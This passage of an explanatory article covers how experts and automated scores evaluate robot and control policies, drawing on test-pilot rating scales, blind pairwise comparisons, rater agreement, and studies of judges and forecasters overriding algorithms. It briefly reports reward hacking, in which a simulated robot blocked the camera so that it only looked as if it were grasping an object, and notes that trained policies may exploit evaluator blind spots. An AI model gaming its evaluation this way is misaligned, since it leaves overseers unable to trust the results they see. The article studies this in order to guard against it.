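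Averaging two 4s and two 7s gives 5.5, which on the scale means considerable to extensive effort for merely adequate performance, a judgement none of the pilots made. Cooper and Harper warned against such arithmetic because the steps on the scale are ordered but not necessarily equal, so moving from 3 to 4 may be a bigger change than moving from 4 to 5. Reporting every rating with its reason is better. Here the pilots agreed about the behaviour but disagreed about how much it mattered, which is a question for whoever sets the requirements.

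According to Bailey and colleagues, such splits typically occur near the boundary between good and bad handling, or when an aircraft's behaviour changes suddenly. Cooper and Harper blamed most large disagreements on poor preparation, especially on pilots answering different questions. In one of their examples, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 (tolerable) for the landing approach, but later said that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4.5. He had rated the aircraft as a pilot, but was now speaking for the airline's management.

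Expert judgements of control policies can be ambiguous in the same way. "I would not run this" could mean that the policy behaved badly, that the old one is better, or that the expert expects problems in August. Bailey and colleagues advise pilots to rate only what they flew. An expert's forecast about August may be valuable, especially if all the rollouts took place in spring, but it should be recorded as a forecast.

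### Comparing two policies blind

Many people find it easier to say which of two rollouts is better than to rate either on a scale. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) ranks robot policies from such comparisons. Raters at seven universities made 612 comparisons among seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm.

For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the rater only the network addresses of the computers running them. The rater arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl", and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. The rater then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing. Raters can use different scenes from one another, because only the two rollouts in a pair have to match.

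Atreya and colleagues call this design double-blind. Blinding was important because some raters had a stake in the result. Karl Pertsch, for example, rated rollouts and was lead author of the paper behind the strongest policy in the test. Even with the names hidden, a rater who has watched hundreds of rollouts may recognise a policy by the way it moves.

To turn preferences into a ranking, the standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

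probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Software then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. If A is stronger than B by 1, raters should prefer A 73% of the time. If B is also stronger than C by 1, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

The model treats all comparisons alike, although a task far too hard for both policies gives little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort comparisons into hidden groups of different difficulty and let each policy's strength vary by group. Within a group, policy A's chance of beating policy B is the chance that A succeeds multiplied by the chance that B fails. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 60%, A wins 32% of comparisons, B wins 12%, and in the rest both succeed or both fail.

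This version produced the most accurate ranking, but with seven policies and the default 60 groups, it fits more than 500 parameters to 612 comparisons. Built-in penalties keep many of the parameters small, but a team with only a few dozen comparisons should probably use the simple model.

To check the rankings, the raters also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress, making 4,284 rollouts. The average progress scores served as the reference. RoboArena's rankings matched this reference much better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favours RoboArena because the reference came from the same scenes and raters as the comparisons, while the conventional test used other scenes. It still shows that a few rollouts of each policy on many tasks can rank general-purpose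 policies well.

### Preferences between equal scores

In 11% of the comparisons, the rater's preference did not match the progress scores. Either the two scores were equal and the rater still preferred one policy, or the rater preferred the policy with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues give several examples with equal scores:

- Both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again.
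- Both nearly completed a task, but one moved decisively and the other got there by chance after several attempts.
- Both closed a drawer most of the way, but one got distracted by some plastic food before returning to the drawer.
- Both picked up a cup they should have pushed. One then let go and returned to its starting position, while the other kept grabbing the cup.
- Both took an object out of a bowl, but only one put it down in the natural place, on the table beside the bowl.

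Some of these reasons are better grounds for overruling a score than others. Dropping an object is a fault, while where to put it down may be partly a matter of taste. Without the written explanations, all five would look the same in the data.

A preference also does not show whether either policy is good enough, because raters can consistently prefer one of two policies that both fail. A release decision therefore needs a rating against a fixed standard as well, such as the test pilot's scale.

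### Collecting the judgements in advance

People have to spend time comparing rollouts for every new policy. The Rater Feedback Score from Waymo, the robotaxi company, reuses earlier judgements instead. Experts score a few reference trajectories, which are possible paths for the car in a recorded traffic scene. Software then scores a new policy by how closely its planned path matches them.

This brings expert knowledge into an automated score and allows for more than one good way to drive, but no expert has looked at the new policy's path. Suppose a van blocks part of the lane, and the experts gave 9 out of 10 to passing it and 6 to waiting behind it. A policy that changes lanes much earlier may drive just as well, but it would score badly because its path is far from both references. Another path might stay close to the one that scored 9 but pass 30 centimetres nearer to the van, and it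 could receive a high score that the experts would not have given it.

Someone who disagrees with such a score should first look at the reference path that determined it. They may disagree with the original experts, or only with how the software defines a close match.

### Disagreement and small samples

Even under good conditions, raters disagree fairly often. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), three people judged 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. The raters did not know which policies they were watching, saw each pair in random order and used the same written criteria. All three chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other.

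When three raters split over two options, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees. Two raters therefore agreed in about 0.80 + 0.20/3 = 87% of cases in the second setting, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The choice was also easy in 67 of the 200 comparisons, where one robot had succeeded and the other had failed. If the raters were unanimous on all 67, they were unanimous on only about 70% of the rest.

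One person's unsupported opinion about a video is sometimes hardly better than an automated one. In the second setting, a single rater matched the majority about 93% of the time, partly because the majority includes that rater's own vote, and eight vision-language models matched it 91.9% of the time on average. In the first setting, a single rater again matched it about 93% of the time, but the models did so only 82.9% of the time. The driving comparison has this weakness too, because it relied on a single annotator.

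Raters sometimes choose the wrong clip by accident, even when the better one is obvious. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing policies on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however easy the choice. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so raters would get about 5% of even the easiest pairs wrong. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that short clips confused raters in one game, where their method failed to get past the first level, so experts should normally see the whole rollout.

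Small samples can mislead experts too. In Wang and colleagues' real-robot trials, the policy X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 140 rollouts and the policy π0.5 in 89. Comparing simulated rollouts of the same two policies, five of the eight models ranked π0.5 higher and three ranked X-VLA higher. An expert who watched ten rollouts of each could easily have become confident that either policy was better.

If two policies are equally good, an expert comparing 20 pairs of rollouts still has about a 13% chance of preferring the new one at least 13 times, and about a 2% chance of preferring it at least 15 times. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 23 pairs if raters prefer the better policy 75% of the time, and about 150 if they prefer it 60% of the time.

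### Knowing which version is new

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 members of the public. Participants watched a simple policy collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. The software then switched to another ready-made policy that fitted the corrections better. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The experimenters had told them that an update could make the policy worse.

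Some participants saw both policies on the same board they had just corrected. They chose correctly 42.0% of the time when the update had lowered the average score across 18 boards. Others, who saw a board on which the two policies' scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Optimism may not explain all the errors. An update could improve play on the corrected board but make it worse overall, so some participants probably judged what they saw correctly. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board but only 65% helped across all boards. The participants were not experts, and experts might do better.

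If experts are checking a score, it is safer to show them rollouts in which the two policies took very different actions than rollouts with the largest difference in that score. Choosing by score would make the evidence depend on the number in dispute. Adding a random sample shows how common such differences in action are. Labelling the policies A and B at random hides which one is new.

### Seeing the score first

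Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result even when it is wrong. Solomon and colleagues cite research on it from the 1990s, including work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, as a reason to expect that people will trust updates too readily. Their experiment tested trust in updates, not deference to an evaluator's score, but an expert who reads the score first is at risk of the same bias.

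Anchoring is a related effect, in which people shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen. Suppose an expert would have given a policy 40 out of 100, but sees that the evaluator gave it 80 and moves halfway towards that score. The expert now gives it 60, and the disagreement shrinks from 40 points to 20. Three experts who have all seen the 80 may also agree closely with one another, which makes their ratings look more reliable than they are.

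An expert who distrusts evaluators may search for faults in anything that scores well. Nobody can remove the score's influence afterwards, whichever way it pushes the expert's opinion, because nobody knows what the expert would have said without it. The expert therefore has to give an opinion before seeing the score.

### Behaviour that only looks successful

Careful, independent raters can all be wrong if the video leaves out what they need to see. The best-known example is from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an early work on training policies with human feedback. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so from the camera's position it seemed to be holding the object.

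This was reward hacking in which people supplied the reward. Raters approved whatever looked like a grasp, so training favoured a policy that looked right from that one angle. More raters watching the same video would not have helped. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

On a real robot, a second camera or a force sensor could serve the same purpose. As with evaluators, it helps to keep at least one of the expert's sources of information out of the policy's training. This matters most when the training reward came from people or from a model that imitates them, because the policy may have learned to satisfy the same kind of judgement the expert will make.

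### A protocol for expert ratings

The following steps combine the aviation rules with the precautions from the robot studies. They apply when an evaluator has already scored an old and a new policy and a team wants an independent expert view.

1. **Write down the question.** Decide whether the experts are choosing between two policies or judging whether one is fit for release. For release, define desired and adequate performance in advance. For a cooling plant, desired might mean holding the chilled water within half a degree of its target, and adequate within one degree.
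2. **Choose at least three experts.** They should know the task and what its failures cost, and should have no stake in either policy. Cooper and Harper advise pilots to judge by their own skill, and test the effect of skill by using pilots with different experience. A team could likewise include both a senior engineer and a night-shift operator.
3. **Let them practise on something familiar.** Bailey and colleagues suggest that pilots start in a simulator with an aircraft they already know. Experts on a cooling plant could start with logs from the trusted old controller. Include a few rollouts with an obvious fault, and find out why if anyone misses it.
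4. **Select the rollouts without using the score.** Take a random sample, and add cases where the two policies acted very differently. Keep the two groups separate in the results. Match the conditions within each pair as closely as possible.
5. **Hide the policies' names, versions and scores.** Randomise which policy comes first. Remove clues such as file names and dates.
6. **Give everyone the same written rubric.** It should define its terms and put the most serious question first, as the test pilot's scale does. For a control policy, the questions could be whether it stays safe, whether it does the job without unreasonable supervision, and whether it is good enough as it is. Tell the experts that the top rating does not mean perfect, because pilots tend to save it in case something better comes along.
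7. **Collect ratings and reasons before any discussion.** Each expert works alone and records both straight after each rollout. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and count how often it occurs.
8. **Repeat some items.** Show about a fifth of the pairs again later, in reverse order and without saying so. An expert who changes sides on nearly half of them is close to guessing.
9. **Reveal the score last.** The experts can then discuss it and change their minds, but the original ratings stay on record beside the new ones, with the reason for each change.

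Several experts are better than one because they judge independently in step 7. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If they talk first and follow the most senior person, the majority is right only as often as that person is.

Suppose a team follows these steps for 40 randomly chosen pairs of days at a cooling plant, and the evaluator scores the new policy higher because it uses less energy. In 29 of the pairs, most of the experts prefer the old policy. If the policies were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the old one would occur about once in 300 tests. In 22 of those 29 pairs, at least two experts separately write that the new policy switches the chillers on and off too often. Anyone can check this by counting the starts in the logs, and it matters because frequent starts wear the machines,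 which the energy score does not include. The experts' case would be much weaker if they had preferred the old policy in only 22 of the 40 pairs and given a different reason each time. Chance would produce a count at least that high in about one test in three.

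## Whether experts improve on scores when allowed to overrule them

The experts in the cooling-plant example have a good case against the score, but overruling it could still turn out worse than following it. Testing this means comparing what happened after people overruled a score with what would have happened if they had followed it. Hardly anyone has done this for control policies, so the best evidence comes from bail judges, child-welfare workers and sales forecasters. Many of their overrides did harm or made little difference, but some people, and some kinds of override, did better than the formula.

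### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared predictions about people made by clinicians, who weighed the facts by judgement, with predictions made by formulas, which combined the facts in a fixed way. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had tested both methods, and in all but one of them the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Some psychologists of the time rejected formulas on principle. Gordon Allport, for example, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so.

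By 1996, 136 studies had compared formulas with expert judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, reported that the formula was almost always equal or better. A later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many of the studies, the two were close in accuracy, and the formula's main advantage was that it cost less.

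Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, draw from this record the general rule that formulas predict at least as reliably as experts, provided both work from the same evidence.

Meehl's example of a justified override violates that condition. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic subject. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in most predictions, and anyone sensible would ignore its prediction.

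The difficulty is that people see broken legs everywhere. If a formula gives yes-or-no verdicts and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the effect of overruling it is

change in correct verdicts = number of overrides × (2q − 1)

where q is the share of the overruled verdicts that were wrong. Suppose the formula is right 80% of the time and an expert overturns 20 verdicts without any special insight. On average, 16 correct verdicts become wrong and 4 wrong ones become correct, a net loss of 12. To do any good, the expert has to pick out cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

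### Bail judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended release in 84% of cases and detention in the rest. The judges, who could overrule it, detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

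A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, which doesn't show how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

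To tell whether judges improve on risk scores by overruling them, we need to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges almost at random within each shift, so they all saw a similar mix of defendants, and some released nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

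| Who goes home | Share of defendants | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | 84% | 13.8% (estimate) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimate) |

The judges kept 17% of defendants in jail, yet the people they released behaved slightly worse than the whole group would have. A judge-by-judge comparison found that their decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

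The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and this was probably not luck. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

Better judges did not overrule the algorithm noticeably less often than the others, and they were no more experienced. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement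 in misconduct rates.

These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The data are too noisy to classify individual judges reliably, so the "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of beating the algorithm is above 10%, and some of them probably don't beat it.

The judges also had little chance to find unusual facts that would justify overruling the algorithm. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained everything the algorithm used and a few other facts, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The law gave them only one goal, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. This makes the study unusually easy to interpret, because a judge cannot defend a bad result by citing another legitimate aim. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates or only violent arrests, or weighted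 each offence by its cost to society.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges under public pressure just before a re-election vote followed recommendations to detain much more often, but misconduct hardly changed.

### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff, who decide which reports to investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The software flagged the highest-risk cases, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close those without an investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some of the real data with zeros in the calculation, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

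*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the staff had seen. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, the staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The staff had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score missed.

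The same researchers returned to the data in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They point out that the fault did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, those shown with too low a score had about 70% higher odds of investigation. Once investigated, they also had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. These families were in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated. The staff were right to investigate them, but may have been responding to what the caller told them without suspecting that the score was wrong.

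Another possibility is that Allegheny's staff paid little attention to middling scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's staff did the same, a faulty score of 13 would have done little damage. They did pay some attention to the software, though. After it arrived, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases whose correct score called for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest.

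The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker and points both ways. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those with a mistaken flag, which looks like successful correction. But Fogliato and colleagues found that staff still investigated cases with a mistaken flag more often than similar cases without one, and that fewer of those investigations led to any help, which would be automation bias. The sample had only 41 mistaken flags, so the 57% rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

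Fogliato and colleagues also mention an earlier accident of this kind, which Bushway and colleagues studied in 2012. Some of the sentences recommended to judges in Maryland were wrong because of human error. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but for violent offences they gave more lenient sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's staff did well because they could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which held the correct data. Many had also learned the job before the score existed. An expert who sees only the evaluator's output has neither advantage.

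The bail study tested whether judges beat a working algorithm, and most did not. The child-welfare study instead tested whether people notice when an algorithm's inputs are wrong. Allegheny's staff could have been good at noticing such errors and still performed worse than the correct score.

### Sales forecasters

Companies usually forecast demand for each product with software that projects past sales, and staff then adjust the forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the changes.

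*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports that the manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which had far more products, adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another.

The usual measure of accuracy in this work is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = average of (|actual sales − forecast| ÷ actual sales) × 100

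If the software forecasts 600 units, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, the error grows from 3.4% to 12.1%. More than a third of the increases at the manufacturers were in the wrong direction. Overall, the adjustments lowered the MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had let staff cut forecasts but not raise them, the MAPE would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) likewise report that increases helped less often than cuts and were more often in the wrong direction, which they attribute to optimism.

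Part of that contrast comes from using the MAPE. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount, so a bad increase can raise the MAPE more than a bad cut can. But at one of the manufacturers, cuts also did better by the median error, which a few extreme cases hardly affect.

Large adjustments improved accuracy and small ones mostly didn't. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that large changes take nerve, because senior managers will ask about them if they go wrong, so people make them only when they know something, such as that a big customer is about to leave. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A change isn't better because it is larger, and a large change made without a good reason does more damage than a small one.

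The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which was more than they expected the shops to sell. Judged as sales forecasts, their upward adjustments raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%. The forecasters had never written down that they were estimating stock needs, so other managers could easily have misread their numbers, and nobody had checked whether the resulting stock levels were sensible.

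### Experiments with people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, as overriding a score does.

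Within that average, combining people with AI beat either alone where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and used much weaker AI than people use now, so AI would probably compare better with people on many of those tasks today.

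Studies of people at work mostly agree with this. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. By contrast, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Angelova and colleagues suggest that doctors may know something the guidelines leave out, but overconfidence could also explain the finding.

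### The evidence from control

The closest evidence on outcomes for control policies comes from shops. An automatic ordering system is a control policy because it uses stock levels to decide how much to order. Fogliato and colleagues summarise several studies of managers who could change such orders or software-set prices, and report that the changes could reduce overall performance. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this in a field experiment with merchants in the automotive industry and concluded that companies should reconsider letting managers overrule such tools, although the effect differed between groups of products.

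Some store managers had good reasons to change the ordering system's orders. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that managers considered the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the system left out. An evaluation that measured only stock and sales would have scored those changes as errors. In business-to-business pricing, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2019) found that people could add value on quotes with unusual or complex features.

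For machines and medicine, there seems to be no published study in which experts repeatedly overruled an evaluator's score of a control policy and researchers then measured whether the experts had been right. The cooling trials compared two controllers but did not test the facility managers' objections to a controller. Research on plant operators has looked at how far they rely on automated fault management, but not at whether their overrides improve results. The study of complex sepsis cases judged doctors' choices by a panel's ratings, not by how patients fared.

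Safety drivers often take over from driving policies, but once a driver has braked, nobody can see whether the car would have stopped by itself, which makes the takeover hard to judge. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, but then the answer depends on another automated evaluation. Rejecting a policy that the evaluator passed causes the same problem as detaining a defendant, because a policy that never runs has no results. Accepting a policy that the evaluator failed does produce results, so a team that looks only at outcomes will learn when it was wrong to accept a policy but not when it was wrong to reject one.

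Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, a team could gather the missing evidence itself. When the experts and the evaluator disagree about two cooling policies that both respect the safety limits, the team could run the policies on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did with the old and new controllers, and see whose choice performed better. After a few dozen disagreements, the team would have evidence about its own experts that it couldn't get from studies of judges.

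### What useful overrides had in common

People did best when they had relevant information that the formula lacked. Allegheny's staff had information from the phone call, and the forecasters who made large changes usually had news about a coming event. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which adjustments based on such news improved forecasts, provided the news was reliable and its effect could be distinguished from random variation. People also adjusted forecasts without such news and often made them worse, partly because they saw patterns in noise.

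But extra information is not enough, since all the bail judges had some and most used it badly. The algorithm doesn't consider an out-of-state address or a history of mental illness, and a judge has to know which of them matters. Similarly, an operator might dislike a cooling policy because it runs an unfamiliar combination of pumps. That is new information, but it only counts against the policy if the combination does harm.

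Whether people should simply overrule less often is less clear. The hiring managers who overrode more often had worse results, but the better and worse groups of bail judges overrode about equally often and differed in which defendants they chose. A limit on overrides would have stopped good ones as well as bad ones. Asking for a specific reason would probably work better, because it stops the small habitual changes that helped nobody in the sales data.

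Feedback seems like the obvious remedy, but most of these people received little that was useful. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers visited did so effectively. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. The feedback judges do notice can make their decisions worse, as when one violent arrest changed how they treated unrelated people. Similarly, an engineer who has just seen a robot break an expensive part may judge the next ten policies differently.

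Even accurate feedback may not stop experts from making harmful adjustments. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept adjusting even though a display showed them that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Someone other than the expert may therefore have to review the record and act on it.

### How far the findings apply to control policies

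Most of this research concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court next month, which nobody can know for certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish these prognostic tasks from diagnostic ones, where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf is a diagnostic question, and people are good at many of those. The bail results therefore give little reason to distrust someone who says the cup is on the floor, but much more reason to distrust an engineer who watches a cooling policy for a week in April and predicts that it will waste energy in August.

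The formulas in this research were also accurate, or at least more accurate than most of the people. Some evaluators of control policies are much less accurate. If a policy usually succeeds, an expert who overturned the "fail" verdicts of a detector like those in FailBench could easily be right more than 50% of the time, which people who overrule an accurate formula tend not to be. These findings therefore apply best to evaluators that have passed a test on similar rollouts.

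Bail judges and their algorithm were predicting the same outcome, which the law had defined, but disputes about control policies are often about what the score should measure. If an expert rejects a policy because it would wear out the chillers, comparing energy bills afterwards will make the expert look wrong whether or not the chillers last. The retailer's forecasters and the store managers were judged in the same way. To judge such an override fairly, the team has to measure what the expert was worried about.

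The largest difference is that a control policy may have been trained on the score. Defendants can do little to lower a score based on their age and past arrests, so the algorithm's mistakes are scattered among them. Training can lead a policy to repeat the particular failures that its evaluator misses. Suppose an evaluator does very well in testing, passing 95% of successes and only 5% of ordinary failures. If a policy succeeds half the time and its failures are ordinary, only 5% of the passes are wrong, so an expert who rejected passes without special insight would be wrong 95% of the time. Now suppose training has found one kind of failure that the evaluator always passes, and the policy fails this way in 60% of rollouts and succeeds in the other 40%. About 61% of the passes are then wrong, and even an expert with no special insight would do better by rejecting them all.

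This makes downward overrides more promising for trained policies than the research on judges and forecasters suggests. Experts can still be wrong, since people approved the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object. No one knows how often experts catch such behaviour in real control systems.

Finally, it takes many decisions to tell whether an expert's overrides help. The bail study had 62 judges with at least 100 cases each, and even that was not enough to identify reliably which individuals were better than the algorithm. A team that releases five policies a year will never learn from its release decisions whether its senior engineer's overrides improve on the score. It can learn much faster by having the engineer judge a few hundred single rollouts with known outcomes, without seeing the score. That would test how well the engineer recognizes success and failure, but not how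 well they predict a policy's future behavior.

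## Deciding between the expert and the score

A team that has tested its experts and its evaluator on rollouts with known outcomes knows roughly how wrong each tends to be. When the two disagree about a new policy, the team can treat them as two imperfect measurements of one quantity, the real difference in performance between the new policy and the old. The decision then takes five steps:

1. Check that the experts and the score are measuring the same thing.
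2. Write down each estimate of the difference, with the likely size of its sampling error and its systematic error.
3. Average the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller total error.
4. Work out the chance that the new policy is really better, and compare it with a threshold based on what each kind of mistake would cost.
5. If the chance is close to the threshold, collect more evidence before deciding.

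If the score measures energy use and the experts are worried about wear on the chillers, averaging the score with the experts' ratings is meaningless because the two measure different things. The team first has to estimate the cost of the wear and add it to the energy bill. If the policy breaks a firm safety limit, the team can reject it without this calculation, because no saving makes up for that.

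### Weighting the two estimates

Each estimate has a total variance:

V = sampling error² + systematic error²

Systematic error here means only the part whose direction is unknown. If the team knows that a score favours new policies by 5 points, it should first subtract 5 points from their scores. An error that raises both policies' scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them.

If the score gets weight w, the experts get 1 − w, and their errors are independent, the average has variance w²V_score + (1 − w)²V_experts. This is smallest when

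w = V_experts ÷ (V_score + V_experts)

which is the same as weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trace the idea of combining estimates to minimise variance back at least to Bates and Granger in 1969.

In an invented example, an automated evaluator scores about 17,000 simulated rollouts each of an old and a new robot policy and finds that the new policy's success rate is 4 percentage points higher. Experts judge about 65 real rollouts of each and find that the new policy's success rate is 10 percentage points lower.

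| | Difference | Sampling error | Systematic error | Total variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +4 | 0.5 | 6 | 36.25 | 0.668 |
| Experts | −10 | 8 | 3 | 73 | 0.332 |

The weighted average is 0.668 × 4 − 0.332 × 10 = −0.65 points, with a standard error of √(1 ÷ (1/36.25 + 1/73)) = 4.9 points, so the two policies are nearly tied. If the errors are normal and the team had no earlier view about which policy was better (a flat prior), the new policy has about a 45% chance of being better.

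More simulation would hardly change this. A hundred times as many simulated rollouts would cut the score's sampling error from 0.5 to 0.05 but its total error only from 6.02 to 6.00, because every new rollout has the same faulty physics. The experts' error is mostly sampling error, so having them judge more rollouts would help. If they judged four times as many and still found −10, their sampling error would be 4, the average would be −4.3, and the chance that the new policy is better would fall to 13%.

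The systematic errors are the hardest numbers to obtain. A team can estimate the score's systematic error by comparing the scored and real differences between earlier pairs of policies that it tested thoroughly on the real system. Those pairs should involve tasks similar to the current one, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that an evaluator's accuracy can vary widely between tasks.

Disagreement between experts gives a lower limit on how often they are wrong, because it doesn't show the mistakes they both make. In *RoboLineage* (2026), two experts separately labelled 500 robot rollouts without seeing the software's verdicts, and agreed on 97.0% of the outcomes. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 1.5% of the time.

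Now suppose an engineer finds that the simulator sometimes lets the gripper pass through the edge of a tray. Nobody knows how much this helped the new policy, so the team raises the score's systematic error to 20. The score's weight falls to 0.15 and the average becomes −7.8. The experts' judgment now largely determines the average, although nobody decided to trust people over software in general.

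The team can check the model's assumptions in two ways. First, the score and the experts are 14 points apart, and with these errors a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time. A gap of 30 points or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the team should then look for a fault instead of averaging. Second, the flat prior treats large differences as no less likely than small ones. If updates usually change performance by about 3 points either way, the estimate shrinks from −7.8 to about −1.0 but stays negative.

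### When the errors are related

The experts and the evaluator may make the same mistakes, for example because they watch the same video from a camera that hides the same failures. An expert who has seen the score also tends to repeat its errors. If C is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight on the score is

w = (V_experts − C) ÷ (V_score + V_experts − 2C)

If the two systematic errors in the first example always go in the same direction, then C = 6 × 3 = 18. The score's weight rises to 0.75, the average changes from −0.65 to +0.5, and its standard error grows from 4.9 to 5.6. The experts add less independent information, so the score, which is more precise, gets more weight.

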